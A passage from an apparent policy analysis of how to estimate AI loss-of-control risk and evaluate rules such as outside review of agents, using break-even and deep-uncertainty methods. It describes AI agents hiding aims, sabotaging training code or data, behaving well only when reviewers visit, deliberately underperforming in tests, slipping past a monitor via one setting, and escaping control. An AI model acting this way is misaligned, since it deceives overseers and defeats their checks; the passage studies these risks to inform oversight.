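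The method still makes strong simplifications. SaferAI did not model the link between an attack's chance of success and the number of people who try it, although an attack that usually worked would attract more criminals. The method's ranges also cover only uncertainty about the average result, not the full variation between attacks. It therefore probably understates the risk from rare, enormous losses, which Murray and colleagues recommend modelling separately.

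### How far the method reaches loss of control

Murray and colleagues have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks that people carry out with AI. They believe it would also suit loss of control, because that risk has an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm. The sabotage example partly fits this description, because the agent is the actor and the steps are reasonably clear.

Other parts of the method fit loss of control less well. There is no baseline without AI, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, and there are no historical rates to start from. Counting attackers and attempts makes sense for ransomware, which criminals use repeatedly, but one corrupted successor might be enough for a catastrophe. When a benefits agency gradually hands its decisions to obedient systems, there is no attacker to count. That case is closer to slow, diffuse risks such as labour market disruption,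 which Murray and colleagues do not claim their method covers.

Loss of control also undermines the method's evidence. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model deliberately underperforms in tests, every estimate based on those tests will be too low. They expect this possibility to outweigh any other input to the risk model. Deliberate underperformance complicates estimates of cyberattacks by people, but it is part of the threat itself when the attacker is an agent with a hidden aim.

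Because suitable experts are scarce, SaferAI has also used language models to play cybersecurity experts. The models' answers were fairly close to those of one of two groups of human experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that this method is circular, since the model making the estimate is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. The problem is especially serious for loss of control, where the analyst would be relying on a possibly deceptive kind of system to estimate how deceptive such systems are.

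SaferAI has since said it is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* is also about misuse. The most careful quantitative work therefore concerns harms that people intend, and estimates for loss of control use much rougher methods.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In an early estimate of the probability of AI takeover, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) broke the argument for an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. It gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the results using the chain rule.

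| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans and understand what power would do for them | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
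| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the six probabilities is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. A reader who is now certain of the first premise would get about 8% from the other five original figures. That adjustment is incomplete, because if such systems arrive well before 2070, there would also be more time for the later steps to happen and less time to prepare for them.

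Carlsmith called the numbers unstable. Low but defensible inputs gave about 1% and high ones about 40%. Even the central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations came to mind.

A common objection is that long chains of steps make almost anything look unlikely. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step pushes the estimate down. If six steps each have a true probability of 90%, the product is 53%, but someone who writes 80% for each will get 26%. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage, many precautions have failed, so the next step should seem more likely than it does today. Finally, the outcome might come about by another route. For example,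 someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive to do so.

Carlsmith accepts that other routes exist, treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for them. Carlsmith replies to the rest of the objection that a short argument can leave conditions unstated even though the outcome still depends on them. Some outcomes require many things to happen, and a bias in one method does not show that another is better. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. This is a weak check, because Carlsmith chose both sets of figures and admits to having grown used to thinking in six steps.

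Bias could also make the estimate too high. Carlsmith notes that the people he discussed the subject with most often were heavily selected for being worried about it. The sensible response to both problems is to have several people estimate chains of different lengths and investigate where they disagree.

The sabotage figure of 0.0006 is also incomplete because it leaves out the possibility that an agent corrupts training data or distorts tests. Even with perfect inputs, it would be a lower bound on the risk of sabotage. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current models are effectively lower bounds because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. Such models can help people find the largest known pathway or compare safeguards, but they cannot show that a system is safe.

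### A simulation that gives 1 in 8

A risk assessment that appeared as a preprint in June 2026 went further and simulated loss of control itself. It put the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070 at the centre of a bow tie. On the left were six threats: runaway self-improvement, power-seeking, deception about aims, loss of the ability to correct the AI, subverted off switches and malicious misuse. Each threat had a starting probability and two or three barriers, and each barrier had a probability of failing. For deception, the central figures give:

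0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027

Here 0.20 is the probability of the threat. The other figures are the failure rates for training a model to accept correction, interpreting and monitoring it, and using alignment techniques that work for more capable systems. The sum for all six threats is about 12%. The simulation then repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time drawing every input from a range around its central value. The median was 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

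That interval is narrow for an event that has never happened because the simulation drew 23 inputs independently, so high and low values cancelled out in almost every run. The same formula gives about 4% when every input takes the lowest value in its published range, and about 30% when every input takes the highest. In the assessment's own sensitivity test, moving only the six starting probabilities together from the bottom of their ranges to the top raised the estimate from 8.2% to 17.9%.

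The assumption that barriers fail independently is especially hard to defend for barriers that appear more than once. Alignment techniques are a barrier to three threats, and the simulation drew a separate failure rate for each. If alignment research turned out badly, all three barriers would probably be weak. The interval therefore shows how much the model's results vary under fixed assumptions, not how well the risk is understood. More runs would add no evidence about the risk.

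The inputs are weak too. According to the notes beside them, many of the ranges have no direct quotation to support them and are inferred from one of a few reports. One note credits Carlsmith with a figure of about 65% for resistance to shutdown, but the two 65% figures in Carlsmith's argument are for powerful systems becoming feasible and for some of them seeking power destructively. The assessment also presents its agreement with earlier expert estimates, including Carlsmith's, as support for its result, but this is not independent confirmation because the assessment took some of its inputs from the same sources.

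A second result appears to contain an error. The assessment gives an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if control is lost, and concludes that safeguards would limit the damage in most scenarios. But its formula multiplies each consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the published inputs give a score of about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds several consequences together. The 1.85 figure is therefore not evidence that a loss of control would be mild.

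### When to use numbers and when to refuse them

Readers can find these faults because the assessment published its formula and inputs. Nobody could have recalculated a risk described only as "significant". Murray and colleagues similarly argue that if a model forecasts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise follows, its makers have a clear reason to review it, whereas a forecast of "significant" harm is hard to prove wrong. Touzet and colleagues add that numbers let decision-makers compare risks and find the steps where a safeguard would do the most good.

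Nuclear safety provides a precedent for a risk analysis whose structure was useful even though people disputed its overall risk estimates. Critics attacked the probabilities in the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had also found that apparently minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures that had preoccupied regulators. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with faults of that kind.

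The comparison is limited because reactor engineers could collect failure rates for pumps and valves. In the sabotage example, a regulator relying only on a record of safe operation would need about 5,000 developer-years without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.0006 a year. It would also have to be sure of noticing any incident that occurred. Contained simulations like those of Huang and colleagues can help rank AI models, but they cannot be used to check an annual probability.

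People also tend to give figures too much weight, especially when they look precise, which Touzet and colleagues warn of as "quantitative bias". Barrett and Baum avoided this danger by giving no probabilities, as did Carlucci and colleagues. But someone still has to choose between safeguards, and if they don't write down a probability, their judgement of how likely a pathway is may just go unstated.

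One compromise is to estimate likelihood in broad bands. Touzet and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues for likelihood levels that can each span an order of magnitude, alongside severity levels. Another is to build several models with different assumptions. Jackson and colleagues argue that two models may give very different estimates of total harm but the same ranking of safeguards, and that this agreement can matter more for a decision than an accurate total. For example, in a simple chain where the inputs are multiplied together, a rule that halves one input halves the result, whatever the other inputs are.

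Numerical estimates are least suitable for showing that a system meets a fixed limit. The US aviation regulator, for example, requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Suppose an AI regulator set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the sabotage pathway. The range of 0.000007 to 0.049 extends far below and far above that limit, so the developer could not show that it complied. With the other three inputs fixed at their invented values, the developer would have to show that the chance of a hidden aim was below about 1.7%, and no existing test of an agent's aims could support so precise a claim.

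## Tracing how a rule would change the outcome

A rule can concern a serious danger and still leave every step of the pathway as it was. To find out whether it would change anything, an analyst can ask seven questions about it, in this order:

1. Whom does it bind?
2. What triggers it, and does the trigger come before the dangerous step?
3. Which step of the pathway does it act on?
4. How much does it change that step if people obey it?
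5. Will people obey it, and can anyone see a breach?
6. What will developers, their rivals and the AI system do in response?
7. What does it cost?

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because questions 1 to 3 require only the text of the rule and a written pathway. If the rule binds the wrong people or takes effect too late, nobody needs to estimate its cost.

A hypothetical rule would require AI developers to let outside reviewers examine an agent's permissions and the safeguards around it, both before the agent starts work on training code or safety research and throughout that work. The closest real arrangement is the *embedded assessment*, in which independent evaluators get much the same access as an employee to a developer's systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the two that had taken place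 by September 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

### Whom the duty binds and when it applies

In the sabotage example, the duty has to apply to the developer during internal deployment, before any customer sees the successor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines four frameworks enacted or proposed in 2025 and finds gaps in how all of them treat internal systems. Some rules apply only when a product reaches outside users, and others exempt research without saying where research ends. An agent that writes training code is doing research, so a broad exemption would exclude the dangerous step from the rule.

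The trigger matters as much as the scope. If the duty applied only when the developer was about to release the successor, the altered code would already have run. Reviewers might still find the hidden aim by testing the successor, but that would probably be harder than finding the altered code.

A review before the agent starts work comes early enough, but one review is not sufficient. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can change internal systems continuously, because no customer depends on a stable version. An agent that could only suggest changes in January may be able to launch training runs by March. Later changes, such as a new model or wider permissions, should therefore also trigger a review, and someone other than the developer should decide whether a change is large enough to require one. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with extra investigations after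 serious incidents or material changes.

### How much the duty changes the step

The duty acts on the third step of the sabotage pathway, where the safeguards miss the tampering. It doesn't affect whether the agent has a hidden aim. Suppose outside review halves the chance of a miss, from 0.30 to 0.15. This is a strong assumption, because outsiders would have to catch half of the sabotage that got past the developer's own reviewers and monitor, which is likely to be the hardest to detect.

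There is some evidence that outsiders can find what insiders overlook. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one, changing a single setting caused the company's software to misclassify an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. But the exercise did not measure a miss rate, since nobody planted sabotage before and after the visit to see how many more cases the company caught.

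The second assessment was more constrained. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. If reviewers of the sabotage example also relied on AI agents, an explanation that misled the developer's monitor might mislead those agents too.

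The size of the effect therefore depends on what access the duty guarantees. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) concludes that auditing only a model's outputs is insufficient, and finds little agreement on how outside assessments should work or what should follow from their results. A reviewer who could only send questions to the agent would never see the training code, and the miss rate might stay at 0.30. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes the effectiveness of such approaches as uncertain. An analyst should treat the halving as an assumption until trials provide a better figure.

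### Compliance and responses

Suppose that only 70% of the covered work goes through review, because the developer leaves out some projects by mistake or on purpose. The average chance of a miss is then:

0.70 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.195

With the other invented figures unchanged, the yearly risk is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.195 × 0.10 = 0.00039. The duty has cut the starting risk of 0.0006 by 35%, or 0.00021.

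This average assumes that the unreviewed work is no riskier than the rest. A developer in a hurry might skip review for the projects where agents have the most freedom. If the unreviewed 30% of the work carries 60% of the risk, the duty halves only the remaining 40%, and the total risk falls by 20% instead of 35%.

Kwon and Casper note that regulators cannot reliably determine on their own which internal systems exist or how a company uses them, so they may not notice when a company skips a required review. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers also have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. Such a clause may persuade a nervous company to volunteer for review, but if a legal duty included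 one, the company could withdraw as soon as the reviewers found a problem.

Developers may also respond in legal ways, such as relaxing internal checks because outsiders now review the work. If a developer's own miss rate on reviewed work rose from 0.30 to 0.40 and review then halved it to 0.20, the average miss rate across all work would be 0.23, and the duty would cut the risk by 23%.

Rivals in countries without the duty would avoid its burden and could gain time. Within one country, though, a duty that binds all developers removes a disadvantage of cooperating under a voluntary scheme. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer that volunteers exposes itself to legal and reputational trouble, while one that stays out is protected.

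Finally, the agent may respond. If it can read the company's internal documents, it may learn what the reviewers examine and when. It could then tamper with training data because the reviewers read only code, or behave well only on the days they visit. Unannounced checks would make it harder for the agent to time its good behaviour, but to catch the tampering, reviewers would need to examine training data as well as code.

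### The break-even calculation

Suppose the duty costs this one developer $500 million a year. The figure is invented, but Charnock and colleagues identify the expenses it would include, such as staff time, vetting, secure equipment and supervised workspaces. Reviews may also slow the developer's work. Because few organisations are qualified to carry them out, evaluators might have to do fewer tests of models before release. Some savings would offset these costs. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a review that prevented a similar incident would avoid such losses even if the incident posed no risk of loss of control.

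Nobody knows how much harm a loss of control would do, so the analyst cannot subtract a rule's cost from its benefit. Sunstein (2014), who ran the White House's regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012, recommends *break-even analysis* for such cases in *The Limits of Quantification*. The analyst works out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost.

One of Sunstein's examples is a 2014 US rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost between $546 million and $620 million, and could quantify only $265 million to $396 million in benefits. It adopted the rule anyway, citing benefits it could not price, such as sparing parents the anguish of killing their own child. On most assumptions, those unpriced benefits would have had to be worth at least $200 million to make up the difference.

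For the review duty, the calculation is:

break-even harm = yearly cost ÷ yearly reduction in risk = $500 million ÷ 0.00021 ≈ $2.4 trillion

The duty is worth its cost if the loss of control it helps prevent would do at least $2.4 trillion of harm on average.

Sunstein suggests three ways to make such a figure useful. The analyst can look for upper and lower bounds, which are decisive if both fall on the same side of the break-even point. Here they don't, because the scenarios that Stix and colleagues priced range from about $30 billion to human extinction. The analyst can also compare the figure with something people have already valued. When Sunstein wrote, US agencies valued a *statistical life* at about $9 million, based on findings that people would pay about $90 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. At that rate, $2.4 trillion equals about 265,000 deaths. If neither method is decisive,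 the analyst can say what information is missing and under what conditions the rule's benefits would exceed its costs. Researchers at RAND took a similar approach to AI in 2025, asking what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs.

The conditions matter because the break-even figure depends on every input. The table varies two of these inputs: the share of work that goes through review and the chance that the agent has a hidden aim.

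| Share of work reviewed | Break-even harm if the chance of a hidden aim is 1% | Same, if 10% | Same, if 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $42 trillion | $4.2 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| 70% | $24 trillion | $2.4 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| 100% | $17 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $0.6 trillion |

If a loss of control would do $5 trillion of harm, the duty passes in every row of the 10% and 30% columns and fails in every row of the 1% column, so the result depends only on the chance of a hidden aim. If the harm were $2 trillion and the chance of a hidden aim were 10%, the duty would pass only with full compliance, and a legislator would have to ask whether inspectors could achieve that. Across the table, compliance changes the break-even figure by a factor of 2.5 and the chance of a hidden aim changes it by a factor of 30. But a government can improve compliance by paying for inspectors, whereas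 it has no direct way to change an agent's aims.

In *Breaking Bad?*, a response to Sunstein, Farber (2014) doubts that break-even analysis improves decisions in hard cases. Agencies use it when they are too uncertain to make a single estimate, and Farber sees little reason to expect their upper and lower bounds to be more reliable. Officials tend to rule out the worst possibilities too early. Farber notes that agencies failed to foresee terrorists using airliners as weapons and a tsunami causing a nuclear meltdown. Years without an accident can make officials more inclined to dismiss a risk. A simple break-even figure may also give them more confidence than the evidence supports.

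Analysts should compare the break-even figure with the average harm, because asking only whether the harm will *probably* exceed that figure ignores how large the worst cases could be. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a loss of control would cost $100 billion and a 10% chance that it would cost $100 trillion. The most likely cost is far below the break-even figure of $2.4 trillion, but the average is about $10 trillion, so the duty passes easily. The analysis should also show how much of that average comes from the worst cases. Farber's criticism is a reason to publish the whole table instead of only its central figure. It is a weaker reason to abandon the method, since an official who skips the calculation still has to judge whether the duty is worth $500 million.

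### The same duty on the other two pathways

The duty can help against escape and independent operation only at the start, because it doesn't bind whoever owns the computers that an escaped copy would run on. Reviewers could check whether an agent can reach the model's weights, send large files out of the company or get past the limits on its permissions. They might also have noticed the configuration errors behind the Claude cybersecurity incidents and a similar error at Meta, but the hypothetical duty would not apply to a cybersecurity test because it covers only agents that work on training code or safety research. Charnock and colleagues avoid this gap by counting internal testing as internal use.

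The duty would do nothing about gradual handover at the benefits agency, because the agency isn't an AI developer and so isn't covered. Extending the duty to the agency would not help much, because an obedient system would pass a review for sabotage. The review might make matters worse if managers took a clean report as a reason to let more assessors go.

### Choosing among rules when the pathways are uncertain

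A government that cannot tell which pathway is most dangerous has to choose among rules that help on different pathways. The table compares three rules that cost the same. The first is the review duty, redrafted to cover testing. The second requires cloud companies to check who is running large AI models on their computers. The third requires developers and public agencies to practise withdrawing an AI system and working without it. The figures are invented, and show how far each rule would cut the risk of losing control on each pathway.

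| Rule | Sabotage | Escape | Gradual handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | 35% | 15% | 0% |
| Cloud company checks | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Practised withdrawal | 15% | 10% | 20% |

An *expected value* criterion weights each column by its share of the total risk. If sabotage accounts for 60% of the risk and the other two pathways for 20% each, outside review cuts the total by 24%, practised withdrawal by 15% and cloud checks by 8%. If gradual handover accounts for 60% instead, practised withdrawal cuts the most, at 17%, compared with 10% for outside review. The method is sensible when people broadly agree on the weights, but they don't agree on the weights for loss of control.

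A *worst-case* criterion needs no weights. It selects the rule with the best result on its least favourable pathway. Here that is practised withdrawal, whose worst result is 10%. The drawback is that a single pathway can determine the choice, however unlikely it is. Another reasonable way to be cautious is the related *minimax regret* criterion, which leads to a different choice here. It measures how far each rule falls short of the best available one on each pathway, and selects the rule whose largest shortfall is smallest. That rule is outside review, which falls short by at most 25 percentage points, compared with 30 for practised withdrawal and 35 for cloud checks.

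Robust decision making tries to avoid depending on a single set of weights. RAND, which uses the method in areas such as water planning, describes *deep uncertainty* as when people do not know or agree on how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. The analyst tests each rule under many plausible combinations of assumptions, looks for what the failures have in common, and then amends the rule. The review duty would fail mostly where hidden aims are rare, where the riskiest work escapes review, or where gradual handover is the main danger. Better enforcement could deal with the second problem, but the government would need another rule for the third.

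It might therefore adopt both outside review and practised withdrawal. If their effects are independent, the pair would cut the risk by about 45% on the sabotage pathway, 24% on escape and 20% on gradual handover, but at twice the cost. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, also argues for using several models, learning as events unfold and involving the public in the analysis. An analyst can still steer the result by choosing which assumptions are "plausible", so the list of assumptions should be public.

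Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of the remaining risk. They acknowledge that AI developers cannot yet offer such strong guarantees, because nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough. Officials also have no standard criterion to look up. According to a post from the Center for Progressive Reform, decision science has no agreed method for uncertain catastrophes, though it has moved beyond the White House budget office's 2003 guidance. The office later revised that guidance, but the government rescinded the revision in January 2025 (Cordes 2026).

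### Rules that mainly produce information

Some rules reduce risk mainly by improving later decisions. A requirement to register large models or report incidents may show whether a stronger rule is necessary, even though it doesn't stop an agent from altering code.

A simple example shows how to value such information. Suppose that a loss of control would do $5 trillion of harm, and that legislators think the chance of a hidden aim is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. With 70% compliance, the review duty would prevent about $105 million of expected harm a year if the chance is 1%, for a net loss of $395 million. If the chance is 10%, it would prevent $1.05 billion, for a net gain of $550 million. Legislators who had to decide at once would adopt the duty, with an average gain of about $78 million a year. If they could find out the true chance first, they would adopt it only at 10%, and the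 average gain would be $275 million. The information is therefore worth up to about $200 million a year.

Real reports would be worth less than that, because no existing test can conclusively determine an agent's aims. Information is worthless if legislators would make the same choice whatever they learned. They can guard against this by deciding in advance which findings would lead to a stricter rule. Otherwise, requesting more evidence can become a way to postpone the decision.

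*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends rules of this type. It argues that process requirements such as registration often have no substantial downside and make it much easier for a government to monitor developers, while limits on how companies may deploy a model need careful cost-benefit analysis. The claim about downsides is persuasive for a short registration form, but the review duty falls between the two kinds of rule. It produces information, but it also gives outsiders access to commercial secrets and may slow research. The information should still count in the duty's favour. If reviewers plant faults and record how many the safeguards miss, regulators will have a measured figure to replace the invented 0.30.

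### When the possible harm has no limit

One objection to the break-even calculation is that it seems to justify any rule with the slightest chance of preventing a loss of control, whatever the cost. If a loss of control could kill everyone and prevent all future generations from existing, the harm has no obvious upper limit. The calculation would then justify a ban on computers as well as the review duty.

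The same reasoning would also justify opposite rules. Suppose one legislator proposes the duty and another proposes to forbid it, because reviews would slow down careful developers and let a careless one take the lead. Each proposal has some chance of preventing extinction, so unlimited harm appears to justify both. To choose between them, someone has to work out how the duty would affect each step, including how rivals would respond.

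Regulatory economists reply that the case for action doesn't depend on assuming unlimited harm. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley accept that one argument from the interests of future generations "overshoots", because it would require people alive today to make extreme sacrifices. They argue that democratic governments cannot use it to guide policy, but that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

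*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much spending the risk could justify. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person. If the risk is spread over 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP each year, depending on how effective the spending is. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP was worthwhile even with no value placed on future generations. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

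These values are large but finite, so a rule can still fail. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all 340 million or so people in the United States would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. The review duty would break even if one loss of control in about 1,400 killed everyone in the country. This is a strong argument for the duty if it cuts the yearly risk by 0.00021. If the agent can evade the reviewers every time, the reduction is zero, so the duty is worth nothing on this pathway however many lives are at stake.

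A rule's drawbacks matter even when the harm it could prevent is vast. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees an "overwhelming case" against current regulation of AI for existential risks because it would obstruct progress with extraordinary benefits. The paper contrasts this with Sunstein's view that, where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability, "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense". Sunstein adds that regulators should achieve that margin by the least costly means. McGinnis is right that delay can lead to deaths, for example if it holds back a medical treatment. That harm belongs in the answer to question 7, where an analyst can compare it with the reduction in risk.

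Looking for the cheapest way to reduce the risk also avoids much of the difficulty of valuing extinction. Suppose a second rule requires two engineers to approve every change to training code. It cuts the chance of a miss from 0.30 to 0.25, the developer follows it 90% of the time, and it costs $50 million a year. The yearly risk falls by 0.00009. That is less than half the reduction from the review duty, but the second rule costs a tenth as much, so each dollar spent on it reduces the risk by more than four times as much. That ratio is the same whether the harm is $1 trillion or $1,000 trillion, because both rules reduce the chance of the same event. A greater harm is a reason to spend more in total, and perhaps to adopt both rules, but not to adopt the more expensive one first.

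Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* that governments cannot eliminate catastrophes and in many cases should not try. They think even a ban that would remove one source of disaster, such as a ban on deepwater drilling, will often be undesirable. Researchers who study deep uncertainty would add that a case resting on one tiny, unsupported probability is fragile, since a slightly different guess could reverse it. The case for the review duty is less fragile because, at $5 trillion of harm, the duty passes in six of the nine cells of the break-even table, and an opponent can identify the assumption on which the other three depend.

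## Finding out whether an intervention would work

Planting faults for outside reviewers to find could show whether they catch as many as the argument for the review duty requires. Nobody can test the duty's effect on the final harm, because that would require losing control of AI many times, both with and without the duty in force.

Analysts have three substitutes for such a trial. Surveys show which measures informed people expect to work. Tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented crisis, show whether those in charge would have the information, powers and plans they need. A real incident shows which safeguards held or failed in that case. None of these can measure how much a rule would reduce the probability of a catastrophe, but each can reveal a weakness in a proposal.

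### What experts expect to work

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, invited 303 experts to rate 27 measures, and 76 completed the survey. The experts said how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks named in the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats such as biological and nuclear weapons, and discrimination. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

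Three measures had the most support from the experts. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, 70% to 86% said the same of risk assessments before deployment, and 62% to 87% said so of independent audits before deployment. Almost two-thirds put independent audits in their top ten.

The survey has no results for loss of control because that was not one of the four risks. AI safety specialists were the largest group of respondents, at 38%, but they rated the measures against the same four risks. Two of the three leading measures also take effect before deployment. If "deployment" means public release, they would come too late in the sabotage example.

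The percentages also measure agreement, not the size of an effect. Every expert could agree that a measure would reduce a risk while expecting a reduction of only 5%. Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. The survey therefore didn't test compliance, which made a large difference to the review duty. Uuk and colleagues accept that the survey may have overestimated the practical effect of some measures. Industry staff, who might have known most about the practical difficulties, made up 17% of those invited but only 8% of those who replied.

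The survey is now mainly a record of expert opinion in August 2024, when the models it covered included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Participants said they could have answered more precisely if the questions had matched each measure to a specific threat, as a threat model does, and that lesson still applies.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a larger study that compares two possible futures. Researchers questioned 272 experts about 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which experts can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Under "business as usual", governments and companies keep their existing practices but add no new measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a less tangible harm on the scale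 of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Dangerous capabilities ranked among the five risks with the most severe expected harm. Even with pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. AI pursuing its own goals did not, but all 24 risks stayed above 5%, so the experts' figure for it with mitigation lies between 5% and 10%.

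These figures are not estimates of the chance of an AI takeover. The $100 billion threshold falls within what Stix and colleagues call bounded loss of control, and people could misuse a dangerous capability without anyone losing control of the system. The figures are also averages, so a few very worried experts can raise them. If nine experts say 2% and one says 82%, the average is 10%.

The 24 figures are also hard to combine. If the risks were independent, five at 10% and nineteen at 5% would give a 78% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, even with mitigation. If they overlapped completely, the chance could be little more than 10%. The experts rated each risk separately, so their answers do not show where the total falls in that range.

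MIT concludes that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under most established risk frameworks. That argument doesn't depend on precise figures, since even a 1% chance of an event that kills a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. But the study offers little help in choosing a rule, because it groups unspecified measures together as "pragmatic mitigations". The gap between the two futures shows how much the experts expect from effort in general, but not how much audits or incident reports would contribute.

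### What exercises show about readiness

RAND's Infinite Potential is the most extensive published series of such exercises covered here. By October 2025, the team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, with more than 1,400 hours of play, according to Girven, one of its members. One scenario, "Robot Insurgency", concerns loss of control. The paper *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of it, beginning in spring 2025.

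Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as the US president's senior national security advisers, and a facilitator led the meeting as National Security Advisor. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like the present one.

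In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

The players struggled most with working out who was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They could not easily do both, but they found some steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening defences for critical infrastructure.

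The players also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous systems, but they did not know which systems were most vulnerable, whether a selective shutdown was possible, or how to arrange one quickly with the companies that owned the systems. In the second turn they wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks that any response would depend on.

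A government can assess its readiness now by checking whether it has a list of critical systems, a contact at each company that runs them, and a way to communicate if the usual networks fail. If it has none of these, a law giving ministers emergency shutdown powers may achieve little, because they would not know what to shut down.

The exercise cannot show how likely such a crisis is. AI agents escaped control in all four runs because the script required it, so more runs would produce the same result. The scenario begins after control has been lost, so it also cannot test a measure meant to prevent the loss. The players' requests are even weaker evidence, since people in a frightening scenario will ask for almost any capability that might help, and these players did not have to pay for it.

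Organisers can use an exercise to test an intervention if they change only one thing between runs. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players a way to attribute the attack quickly. Suppose four groups have this tool and four do not, and four of the eight groups choose a response that suits a rogue AI agent. If three of those four had the tool, the evidence would be weak, because chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable about a quarter of the time. If all four had it, the probability of getting that result by chance would be 1 in 70. Even then, the organisers would have shown only that the tool helps people choose well in a two-hour meeting, and they would still not know whether anyone can build it.

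Exercises can also start earlier in a pathway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes one in which participants receive ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI developer. This is closer to the sabotage example, where people may find it hardest to decide whether anything has happened. A developer could run a version for its own staff and time how long they take to withdraw a successor when someone has clear authority to order it and when nobody does.

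### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

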